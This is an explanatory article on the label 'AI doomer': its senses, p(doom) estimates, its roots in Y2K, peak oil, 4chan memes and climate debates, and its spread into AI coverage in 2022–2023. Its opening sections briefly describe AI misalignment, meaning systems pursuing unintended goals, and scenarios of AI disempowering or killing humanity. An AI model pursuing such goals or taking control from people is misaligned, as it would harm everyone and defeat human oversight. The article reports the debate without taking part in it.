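# The label "AI doomer": where it came from, how the press took it up, and who accepts it

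## What "AI doomer" means

"AI doomer" is a name for people who think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Outsiders usually apply it, often as an insult. More generally, a doomer is someone others consider extremely pessimistic or fatalistic about a global problem, and people used the word about oil and climate before they used it about AI. "Doomerism" is the outlook associated with the name, whether or not the people called doomers accept it.

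The dispute over AI risk has reached heads of state. In September 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, publicly urged a slowdown, and some of them said the technology might kill everyone. President Donald Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Readers who see "doomer" in such coverage cannot tell from the word alone what the person it describes believes, because speakers use it in at least five senses. Telling these senses apart requires a few ideas from the debate about AI risk.

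### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from a catastrophic risk, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population across a wide area but from which humanity could recover. Their historical examples of catastrophic risks are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people; civilization rebuilt after both.

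Besides extinction, Grey and Segerie list two other outcomes that AI might bring about. Advanced systems could permanently disempower humanity, so that people live on but can never regain control over important decisions. Or a government could use AI to set up a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. "Existential" therefore covers more than extinction, a difference that causes a good deal of confusion later on.

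Grey and Segerie sort the ways this might happen into three kinds. People may misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen. An AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Or societies may hand over so much of their work and judgment to AI that humans gradually lose control without anyone intending it. Grey and Segerie also report that some people worry about existential risks they consider unlikely because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so prevention has to come first. A person who accepts that argument can support costly precautions while expecting things to turn out fine.

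### What a p(doom) figure states and leaves out

People in this debate often state their p(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, the number expresses a degree of belief. It isn't a frequency measured from past cases, since nobody has observed many civilizations building advanced AI. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% is like a sports fan who gives a team a 20% chance of winning and would accept a bet at four to one, even if the two sides have never met. Despite the word "doom", a p(doom) of 20% doesn't mean that catastrophe is certain, since it leaves an 80% chance that none happens.

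The argument for using numbers is that people can use the same word for very different levels of risk. One speaker may say "I'm optimistic" and mean a risk below 1%, while another may mean a risk below 20%. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and then put the risk at about 15%.

But a percentage alone can also be ambiguous. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of the different questions that people answer with one. Some people mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, while others mean the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. Others mean the chance that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across the board, assuming somebody does. That assumption alone can double the estimate. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that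 anyone builds AGI this century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. She could honestly give either 10% or 20% as her p(doom).

People also differ on which outcomes count as doom. A commenter under King's essay imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that humanity will very probably lose control to AI but that AI will probably not kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom, so she puts the probability of doom at 90%. Bob counts only extinction and puts it at 5%, although he and Alice expect the same things to happen. AISafety.info adds that some people include catastrophes from human misuse of AI, while others count only those caused by misaligned systems. An estimate also may or may not account for future efforts to prevent the disaster, and listeners can rarely tell which.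 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, specified both an outcome and a deadline when he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

King concludes that people who worry about AI should stop using the term "p(doom)", partly for tactical reasons. He thinks it has become a sign of membership in one subculture, and that it helps outsiders treat "doomers" as a single group, which they can dismiss as soon as any one member argues badly.

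### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known public expression of concern, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence includes no number for the risk. According to the preamble of the *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to make it widely known how many of them shared these worries.

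The signatories matter to the history of the word because many were established figures in AI and other fields. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Other signatories include Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

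Signing doesn't commit a person to much, because the sentence gives no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it, and a signatory could oppose every AI law proposed so far without contradicting it.

### Three groups in the argument

"AI safety" refers both to research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI and to the community that does this work. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the community in the San Francisco Bay Area, tells TechTarget in *Beyond AI doomerism* that some members consider an AI takeover highly probable, while others consider it only possible. He adds that many are excited about AI as well as afraid of it.

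Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Many call their position effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Kaplan describes a version in which even human extinction would be acceptable as long as intelligence advances in the universe, but people can want faster progress without holding that view.

AI ethics critics concentrate on harms AI does now, such as racial bias, political manipulation and deepfakes, and regard talk of extinction as hype or a distraction. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a public that has to choose between AI apocalypse and AI redemption will overlook data centers and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Accelerationists and ethics critics agree on little, but both have reason to want a dismissive word for people who talk about extinction.

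### The senses of the label

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site by specialists and volunteers who want AI to turn out well, distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. In the broadest, a doomer thinks AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. The site's *What is an "AI doomer"?* attributes this view to many AI researchers, engineers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies, and cites the extinction statement as evidence. The word "doomer" suggests despair, so it fits Hassabis badly, since he runs one of the companies building the technology.

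A narrower sense reserves the name for people who think extinction highly probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the standard example. He and his colleagues expect humanity to fail and still think it worth trying to succeed. TechTarget's definition comes close to this one: AI doomerism is the position of "a particularly extreme subset" of those who worry about existential risk. Neither source says how probable is probable enough. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed replacing the word with bands of p(doom), which AISafety.info reproduces:

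| p(doom) | Bensinger's name for the person |
|---|---|
| below 2% | AGI risk fractionalist |
| about 2–20% | AGI-wary |
| about 20–80% | AGI-alarmed |
| above 80% | AGI-grim |

None of these names has caught on.

In the fatalist sense, a doomer believes that extinction is inevitable and resistance pointless. People who know the word from climate politics may well understand it this way, but AISafety.info considers such fatalism uncommon where AI is concerned. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei tells readers to avoid doomerism, by which he partly means the belief that doom is inevitable. He calls that belief both false and self-fulfilling. He also extends the word to thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", which is a complaint about how people reason and not directly about how high they think the risk is. Amodei signed the extinction statement and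 is himself a doomer by AISafety.info's broadest definition, but he can consistently disapprove of doomerism as he defines it.

In practice, "doomer" has two further senses. One covers anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* opens with a State Department-funded report that compared the threat from AI to nuclear weapons and recommended possible jail time for unauthorized AI development. The article also ascribes a belief in extinction to the people it describes, so it is a mixed case, but The Daily Beast is alarmed by their influence on policy. The other sense is broader and refers to a political opponent with money. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His use of the word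 doesn't indicate anyone's p(doom). AISafety.info notes that how likely AI is to cause extinction and what to do about it are partly separate questions, which "doomer" tends to conflate.

The other practical sense covers AI executives who warn about their own products. In April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane complained of doomers with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* applied the word to the industry instead, arguing that executives had told the public for years that AI could destroy the world. Altman said in 2015 that it would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world" and that great companies would arise in the meantime. "They were the doomers", Gizmodo concludes, at least when it was convenient. Since Gizmodo also thinks the warnings were partly a sales tactic, a doomer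 in this sense only has to warn of doom in public, whether or not they believe in it.

Some uses fall outside all of these. AISafety.info reports that people have applied the word to the prediction that AI will put artists out of work, and to the view that AI is doomed to remain incapable, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky fears. People also use "doomer" for those who are gloomy about technology in general, though many AI doomers are optimistic about every other technology.

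### One researcher, five answers

Suppose a university researcher, Ruth, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. She wants governments to require a license before a company trains a very large model. Neither her estimate nor her policy is very unusual.

Ruth is a doomer in AISafety.info's broadest sense, since she takes extinction seriously enough to give something up to prevent it. She is not one if the word requires thinking extinction highly probable, because she puts the chance at 10%. Bensinger would call her AGI-wary. But his bands are based on p(doom), which covers more than extinction, and she has only estimated the chance of extinction. If she also sees a 15% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control, her p(doom) is 25%, which would make her AGI-alarmed even though her views haven't changed.

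The fatalist sense excludes Ruth, because she wouldn't campaign for licenses to prevent extinction if she thought it was unpreventable. The sense that covers anyone who wants AI regulated includes her, regardless of her 10% estimate. It would also include a colleague who puts extinction at one in a thousand and wants the same licenses because of fraud and cyberattacks, but not one who shares Ruth's estimate and expects regulators to make matters worse. Gizmodo's sense doesn't fit her because she isn't an executive, but it would if she left the university to found an AI company and repeated her estimate to a Senate committee.

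So a reporter who calls Ruth an "AI doomer" is correct in two of the five senses. Readers who learned the word from arguments about the climate may still think he means that she has given up.

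## How "doomer" was used before AI

### From judges to the millennium bug

"Doomer" first meant someone who passes judgment. Wiktionary quotes Thomas Lodge using it in 1590: "Are not the heavens doomers of men's deedes?" Merriam-Webster's unabridged dictionary lists that sense as archaic and gives another, "a prognosticator of doom". Merriam-Webster's separate slang entry defines the modern doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done. It gives AI and the climate as examples of what a doomer might be pessimistic about.

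Dictionaries are a poor guide to when the modern meaning of "doomer" appeared. Merriam-Webster gives no date for it, and Wiktionary's oldest quotation for the sense "someone who expects collapse" is from 2009. People had been calling each other doomers online since at least 2000.

The earlier uses come from the argument over the Y2K bug, a flaw in software that stored years as two digits and so might mistake 2000 for 1900. The *Y2K Glossary* by Kevin Shay, a writer who later collected newsgroup posts from the period, defines a doomer as someone who predicted problems severe enough to bring "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase so common that people shortened it to TEOTWAWKI. Doomers called anyone less worried a "polly", after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of *Pollyanna*.

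On 3 January 2000, as the predicted Y2K crisis failed to arrive, a newsgroup member named Ken Winters explained how the alarm had spread, in a post that Shay republished in *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2008). He wrote that "the doomers" had spent three to five years writing books and building up scenarios, while people who weren't worried had little reason to write anything. Winters was an opponent, and his post doesn't show whether they used the name for themselves. They weren't resigned, since they stockpiled supplies and kept bags packed in case they had to flee.

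### Peak oil

A few years later, the word became a common self-description among people worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. Many of them had read Matt Savinar's website Life After the Oil Crash. A writer using the pseudonym "Doctor Doom" summarized the site's argument in Peak Oil Debunked's *307. Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006). In this account, production starts to decline long before the oil runs out. Switching to other sources would take energy, which the decline would make scarce, and those sources couldn't support civilization at its current level anyway. Because modern farming also depends on fossil fuels, billions of people would die of starvation or in wars over what remained. The writer recalls that he "went into a black despair" and "became a doomer".

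Members of one peak-oil message board used "doomer" as a half-joking category. In February 2005 a member listed the board's best posters and marked each as an optimist, a moderate or a doomer, meaning someone who thought it was all over for the human race. A month later, another member would not let a fellow poster, who had written a book on the subject, use the name. Doomers "slink into their holes", the member wrote, and nobody who thought effort was futile would go to so much trouble. Within weeks, then, members were using the word both for someone who expected collapse and for someone who had given up. By August the board had a thread called "Being a happy doomer".

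In March 2008, Patrick White wrote about doomers in Toronto's *Globe and Mail*. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, used his website to encourage readers to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Both men expected terrible things, but neither had concluded that people's actions no longer mattered.

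Others disliked the name. Toby Hemenway, who wrote about sustainable farming, admitted that many people in the peak-oil community had "an apocalyptic bent" but reported that many also "chafe at the label of doomer" (Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*). After he suggested in an article that peak oil might bring only widespread unemployment and hardship, hundreds of people wrote to tell him he was a naïve optimist. Doctor Doom, who preferred "realist", also became what doomers called an optimist once he stopped thinking that collapse was inevitable, although he still thought that oil production was at or very near its peak and that people needed to act immediately.

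Outsiders mostly used the word to mock. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) begins "If you think RTH is nuts, take a look at the Doomers", referring to the local website Bull was writing for, and then quotes a *Toronto Star* article about the "high priests of the doomer set". Bountiful Energy (2010), a blog critical of the oil argument, made a more substantial complaint, accusing "oil doomers" of treating their case as unquestionably correct and the fall of civilization as absolutely inevitable. In *Apocalypse, Not* (2010), Hemenway noted that some peak-oil advocates had taken over the acronym TEOTWAWKI ("the end of the world as we know it") from the failed Y2K predictions, and wrote that this heritage alone was enough to make him skeptical of their negativity.

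### Did peak-oil doomers give up?

The accusation that doomers help cause the disaster they predict is also older than the argument about climate. Doctor Doom divided doomers into "fatalists", who thought there was nothing to do but wait for the end, and "powerdowners", who looked forward to a simpler farming life afterwards. He argued that if powerdowners convinced everyone that collapse was unavoidable, people might bring it about by surrendering to it instead of looking for alternatives.

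There is some evidence on how people with these beliefs behaved. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of American studies, surveyed readers of two popular peak-oil blogs for a book published in 2015. Resilience's review *Peak Oil* (2017), by Frank Kaminski, gives his main results:

| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | nearly 75% |
| Cut down on driving | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
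| Changed occupation | about 20% |
| Nothing | 11% |

These aren't the habits of people who think action is pointless. But blog readers who answer surveys are probably more committed than most, so the figures may overstate how much the average believer did.

Schneider-Mayerson found that peak-oil believers generally dismissed political activism and prepared as individuals. He attributed this partly to disaster films and partly to a broader American shift toward libertarian ideas. Kaminski, who shared the believers' outlook, thought the films had little to do with it. In his view, people avoided national politics because they had good reason to expect large institutions to cope badly with scarce oil. He also pointed to an exception, the Republican congressman Roscoe Bartlett, who co-founded a peak-oil caucus in 2005 and quoted from Savinar's site on the floor of the House.

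A reviewer for *Inside Higher Ed*, quoted on the publisher's page for Schneider-Mayerson's *Peak Oil*, agreed with the critics and called the belief in inevitable collapse "stupefying, if not self-fulfilling". The survey partly supports that criticism, since believers did a great deal to protect themselves and their families but comparatively little to change government policy. It can't show that the belief caused them to withdraw from politics, because people who already distrusted politics may have found the oil argument more convincing.

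### 4chan's cartoon doomer

By 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were drawing a set of characters whose names rhymed with "boomer". They based the drawings on Wojak, an already popular meme showing a simple outline of a wistful bald man. MEL Magazine's *4chan's 'Doomer' Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* traces the set to the "30-year-old boomer", who drinks Monster Energy, rides around on his lawnmower and can't see that his life isn't that great. The "zoomer" is younger and devoted to the video game *Fortnite*. The men in their twenties were the contented "bloomer", the vaguely defined "gloomer" and the doomer.

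The doomer character first appeared in September 2018 on the 4chan board /r9k/. He usually wears a black cap and a hooded sweatshirt, and he smokes. In February 2020, Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in *The Atlantic* that doomers "have simply stopped trying", in a passage that Wiktionary reproduces. She wrote that they no longer pursue friendships or relationships, and that they enjoy nothing because they know the world is coming to an end.

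This character has little in common with Chefurka or Lisle. He works a menial job, drinks, and stays up at night going over happier memories. The cause of his doom is almost incidental and varies by meme. It might be the climate, oil or a more personal problem such as opioid addiction. A critic could check an oil doomer's theory about energy supplies, and could check Doctor Doom's theory too. The cartoon gives a critic much less to check because it depicts a mood.

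It's also hard to say who was mocking whom. 4chan's users made the characters to make fun of people, but MEL Magazine says the site's depressed users identified with the doomer, and describes the other characters as fantasies about easier lives. The magazine also connects the doomer with the "black pill", an online belief that trying to escape one's misery is pointless, and reports that some of the memes contained antisemitic tropes and an interest in domestic terrorism. Based on reading memes, its writer speculated that the next mass shooter might identify as a doomer, but ended the article by admitting to being "a bit of a doomer myself".

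A female version followed, and Know Your Meme's *Doomer Girl* dates the first known example to 2 January 2020. The character has black hair, a choker and a sad expression. Martinez wrote in *Doomer Girl is the new voice of a classic meme* that the memes express cynicism and disillusionment, often with deliberate exaggeration. Tiffany wrote that the character soon moved from 4chan to sites such as Tumblr, often because women there claimed her for themselves.

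It is unclear whether 4chan users took the word from the oil forums; they may have arrived at it independently by changing one letter of "boomer". According to Merriam-Webster, "boomer", as in "OK boomer", and "zoomer" probably influenced the present use. That may well explain why the word caught on with a younger audience, but people were arguing about doomers long before the cartoon appeared.

### Climate

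Climate pessimists had also been called doomers for some years. In 2009 the writers Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project, whose manifesto declared the fight against climate change lost and a collapse inevitable, according to a *New Yorker* article. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that critics called Kingsnorth and his sympathizers "doomers" and "nihilists".

The word reached a much larger audience in 2019, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a *New Yorker* essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe. Commentators used "doomer" in the argument that followed, while members of Facebook groups such as the Near Term Human Extinction Support Group shared the essay enthusiastically. That November James Purtill, a journalist at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, described these groups in an article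 whose headline called them "doomer Facebook".

Some people accepted the name. In March 2020 the BBC reported on "self-described 'climate doomers'" and said the closest thing they had to a manifesto was "Deep Adaptation", a self-published paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times. Bendell claimed that there was no chance of averting a breakdown of civilization in the near term, and that people should prepare to live with the consequences. In September 2020 *The Guardian* ran an article headed "Meet the doomers", about young American voters who had lost hope on climate. One of them, a 20-year-old student, agreed with almost everything "so-called doomers" believed, including that individual action makes little difference.

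The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and its "doomist framing" a new form of "crypto-denialism" that would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change outright. People called doomers have faced this accusation ever since. Someone who thinks catastrophe is certain sees no use in cutting emissions and so, like someone who denies that the planet is warming, has little reason to support a policy that would cut them.

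Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt supported Mann's claim about the science in an essay for openDemocracy in July 2020, arguing that "Deep Adaptation" relied heavily on misinterpreted climate research. His claim about inaction is harder to establish. Bendell did ask people to act, by preparing for a breakdown, and the peak-oil survey suggests that people with similar beliefs will prepare. But Mann meant inaction on emissions, which such preparations do little to reduce.

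Mann's argument also applies only to people who think catastrophe is certain, or so close to certain that effort is wasted. Someone who thinks it likely but preventable has more reason to act than an optimist does. Mann nevertheless applied "doomist" quite widely, counting David Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth*, a bestselling account of what warming could do, among the prominent doomist narratives. He also treated doomism as a mood anyone might fall into, and told *The Guardian* in 2021 that he sometimes did.

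In a *Guardian* article of June 2025 that Merriam-Webster quotes, Genevieve Guenther separates three attitudes that people lump together. Some doomers despair because they have misunderstood the science and think collapse within 20 or 30 years is certain. Others take a nihilistic pride in being the only ones who can face the truth, and Guenther feels "disdain" for them. A third group is politically frustrated, believing that powerful people are happy to let the world burn. Guenther finds this the most reasonable kind of doomerism, and would answer it by urging people to call their elected officials and put pressure on their employers.

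### What the word brought to AI

When people began to call AI researchers doomers, the word already had several associations that don't fit together well. Y2K and peak oil had linked it to expectations of collapse, stockpiled food and false alarms. The 4chan cartoon of a sullen young man who has stopped trying had added resignation. The climate dispute had also made the word an accusation, because it led a wide audience to believe that pessimists keep everyone else from acting.

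In March 2005, a member of an oil forum objected that "doomer" implies fatalism. Some AI researchers later made the same complaint, probably without knowing about the earlier one.

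## How the word reached AI and the headlines, 2022 to 2023

### "Death with dignity", April 2022

By April 2022, people were using the word "doomerism" about AI on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had founded and that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. On April Fools' Day he published a post there that most commenters treated as a serious statement of his views. He wrote that MIRI, his institute, had failed to solve the problem of misalignment, and that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve it "or even try very hard". He argued that since survival was "unattainable", people should work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

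Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. On that scale, doubling the odds from one in a million to two in a million earns as much dignity as doubling them from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. Anything that raises the odds also raises their logarithm, so a reader who followed his advice would do the same work as someone who simply wanted humanity to survive, but wouldn't have to believe the work would succeed.

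Some readers took the post as a surrender anyway. In a reply that other commenters admired, one member wrote that trying to die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds, and that the post would probably push people "towards ineffective doomerism". The complaint was about morale, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's pointed out further down the thread that it didn't seem to dispute his p(doom).

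Another commenter was more worried about people who refuse to be pessimistic. They imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. Evidence accumulates that the project is hopeless, but the inventor won't accept it because the stakes are "too high for doomerism to be entertained". The commenter thought this person should face the bad news and switch to something possible, perhaps flying cars. Both commenters used "doomerism" to mean a state of mind, and a third meant something similar when they were disappointed to see Yudkowsky "doomposting". This usage is close to how 4chan's users had drawn the cartoon doomer.

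*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a later LessWrong post, describes how events in April 2022 made many people much more pessimistic about humanity's future. Its author had responded at the time with a "quick guide" that told readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and not act rashly. Both titles use "doom" for something that might happen to anyone, and neither calls the reader a doomer.

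Somebody may well have used "doomer" or "doomerism" about AI before April 2022. Old forum threads are easy to search, but much of the argument took place on Twitter and in private chats, where early uses are harder to find.

Accelerationists also began to organize on Twitter that year. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote that they bonded in the site's audio rooms and in group chats over memes and "shared scorn" for people they called "decels", short for decelerationists, and "doomers". The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted his article as *The Automation Race*. The blog post *Effective accelerationism [e/acc]* (2023) dates Roose's article to 10 December 2023, so accelerationists were using these names by then, but the article does not establish whether they used them in 2022.

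The word may therefore have reached AI by two routes, as a worry among people who took the risk seriously and as an insult from people who didn't. One LessWrong member later reported that people at several AI safety organizations in Berkeley commonly used "doomer" without meaning it as a slur. Another was surprised that anyone said it in person, because they had seen it mostly as an insult on Twitter.

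### From a mood to a kind of person

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Matteo Wong, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, wrote in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that "the doomers went mainstream practically overnight" that year, because ChatGPT moved the fear of a computer takeover from films into sober public discussion. He was applying the name in hindsight. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan put the change a little later in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They called 2023 the year extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", and noted that 10 Downing Street had invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The accounts are compatible, since governments might be expected to react some months after the public. Both describe when the idea spread, but the name took longer to spread.

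In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. One host joked that he might need counseling from his co-host, then introduced Yudkowsky as someone working to ensure that advanced AI "doesn't come kill us all", or at least doesn't ban cryptocurrency. Through the interview, many people who had never visited LessWrong heard the site's most pessimistic argument from the person who had done most to develop it.

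Writers hadn't settled on a name for that argument. In March the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* why he was "still not fully on board with the Orthodox AI doom scenario", in which a misaligned AI releases self-replicating nanobots that turn everyone to goo. Soon afterwards, in *On being wrong about AI*, he used the word "doomers" for some of the community's members. They thought he was far too low in recently putting the probability that AI destroys all humans at 2%. Aaronson wrote that they were called "doomers" because their own estimates tended to fall between 10% and 95%.

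He joked that he had reached his 2% by a rigorous method, taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends in that community might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. The result, about 2.2%, would let both groups sneer at him equally.

Another blogger, also writing in March 2023, set the threshold higher and used "doomer" for someone who thinks catastrophe more likely than not. He listed the estimates of several well-known people, from Aaronson's 2% to Yudkowsky's 90% or more, and noted that only Yudkowsky's was above 50%. He said there were others, but he had trouble thinking of "other doomers" who were famous and had given a number. He put the average estimate among people working on AI alignment at about 30%. Someone with that estimate would have been a doomer to Aaronson but not to this blogger, although the two men knew many of the same people.

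### Spring 2023: a demand for something shorter

That same month Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, complained on Twitter that people had publicly called him stupid before, but never as often as "the 'AI is a significant existential risk' crowd". The tweet appears in Zvi's *AI #1*, the first issue of a newsletter about AI. LeCun's phrase is accurate but too long for a headline. By the middle of April he was writing about "AI doomers", a more convenient name that he may have used earlier.

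In between, the crowd had become much more visible. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures and much media attention. It also drew heated criticism from researchers who thought it neglected harms that AI companies were already causing. News reports and open letters increasingly presented the argument as one between two camps, and reporters who wrote about it that way needed a name for each. Bristow and colleagues consider the two-camp picture a caricature.

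Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen". *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* quotes the passage. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

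The article gave critics a more specific target than a gloomy outlook. The software engineer Vivek Haldar made a video about it and published the script as *AI doomers will doom us*. By "AI doomers" he meant a movement around Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he called its bible. Haldar traced the movement to longtermism, the view that people today should give very great weight to the interests of future generations. Bostrom had estimated that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> minds, and Haldar thought people could use such a number to excuse almost any suffering today.

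Haldar's main objection concerned enforcement. He argued that to stop anyone from training an AGI, inspectors would have to look inside every data center, and manufacturers would have to build specialized AI chips that report what people run on them. But a determined group could use ordinary processors, so the authorities would end up monitoring all computation, and then the factories that make the chips. Haldar said none of the podcast hosts who interviewed Yudkowsky had asked him about this. The objection would apply to anyone who wanted such a ban, whatever their p(doom).

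By now even people in the field were unsure what the word meant. On 2 April Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked on Twitter whether he counted as a "doomer". He doubted that robots would take over the world, but he was very concerned that convincing misinformation would undermine democracy. One person replied that a doomer is anyone who skips the conversation and appeals to "populist fearmongering". By that definition, the word describes how someone argues, and a person could hold Yudkowsky's exact beliefs without being a doomer.

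One LessWrong commenter rejected doomerism "both as a mindset and as a factual likelihood". He said the mindset could close people's minds to real solutions, and he put his own p(doom) at 10% at most. Few people separated the two so carefully. Readers told that a researcher "rejects doomerism" can't tell whether the researcher thinks the risk is small or thinks it is large and refuses to despair.

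In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI (Fortune, 2026), and at the end of the month he signed the extinction statement. "Doomer" had described a fairly small community with its own forum and jargon. Now some of the most prominent people in AI were publicly saying something this community agreed with, and journalists could call them doomers too.

### "The AI Doomers' Playbook"

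Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had written a book about the public backlash against technology companies, published an early attempt at a definition in mid-April, in an article called *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* on the technology policy blog Techdirt. She began by complaining that respected newspapers and magazines had taken up the kind of scare story she expected from tabloids. She named three people: Sam Altman, Yudkowsky, and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who had given a presentation on how AI could wipe out humanity.

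She then gave six criteria for spotting an AI doomer. In her account, doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, don't bother with evidence for them, and have consumed too much science fiction. They say that AI's godlike power means it should be stopped, that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore give them money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore the downsides of what they propose. Someone has to meet all seven to count as a doomer. Weiss-Blatt decided that Harris and Yudkowsky did and that Marcus didn't.

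Two of these criteria assume that doomers are wrong. If a doomer is by definition someone with fake scenarios and no evidence, then a person who produced good evidence of an extinction risk wouldn't count as a doomer, however alarmed they were. The definition can't help readers decide whether Yudkowsky's argument is sound, because they must decide that before they can tell whether he fits it. The criterion about money concerns motives, which are hard to observe.

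Altman doesn't fit the definition either, because he wasn't asking anyone to stop building AI. Weiss-Blatt nonetheless discusses him first and introduces him as one of the "AI doomers" who had shaped the recent panic. She thought his warnings were marketing, since saying that a product might destroy the world implies that it is very powerful. She did have evidence that he was a doomer in an older sense of the word. In 2016 he had described his own preparations for a disaster, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Y2K and peak-oil doomers had stockpiled in much the same way.

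Readers extended her list in the comments, adding Bostrom, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist better known for criticizing social media. When someone cited a *New York Times* interview with Bostrom as more evidence that the paper loved AI doomers, another reader objected that the piece was "hardly 'AI doomer'". In the interview, Bostrom had said that the transition to superintelligence carried significant risks, some of them existential, but he had mostly discussed whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

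### June and July: "doomerism" in national headlines

On 2 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement, *The Atlantic* published Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". It opens with "the merchants of artificial intelligence" warning once again about "the existential might of their products". Wong meant Altman and the other executives who had signed the statement and had spent the preceding weeks calling for limited regulation. In this headline, "doomerism" is something companies do in public, whether or not their executives feel despair or even concern. "Decoy" belongs to a wider argument about whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms.

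The article also appeared in news feeds under a different headline, *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023), which carries the same accusation without the word "doomerism". So the word's appearance in a headline isn't good evidence that the writer's argument depends on it.

Four days later, the blog post *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023) used the term for the online community, not the executives. It said the fears about AI came from "a unique group of people with peculiar ways of thinking", and that anyone who judged the ideas without knowing about the group would miss essential context. Within a week, "AI doomerism" had been used to mean both a sales pitch by some of the most powerful people in the industry and the beliefs of a subculture that had worried about AI for years before the industry took off.

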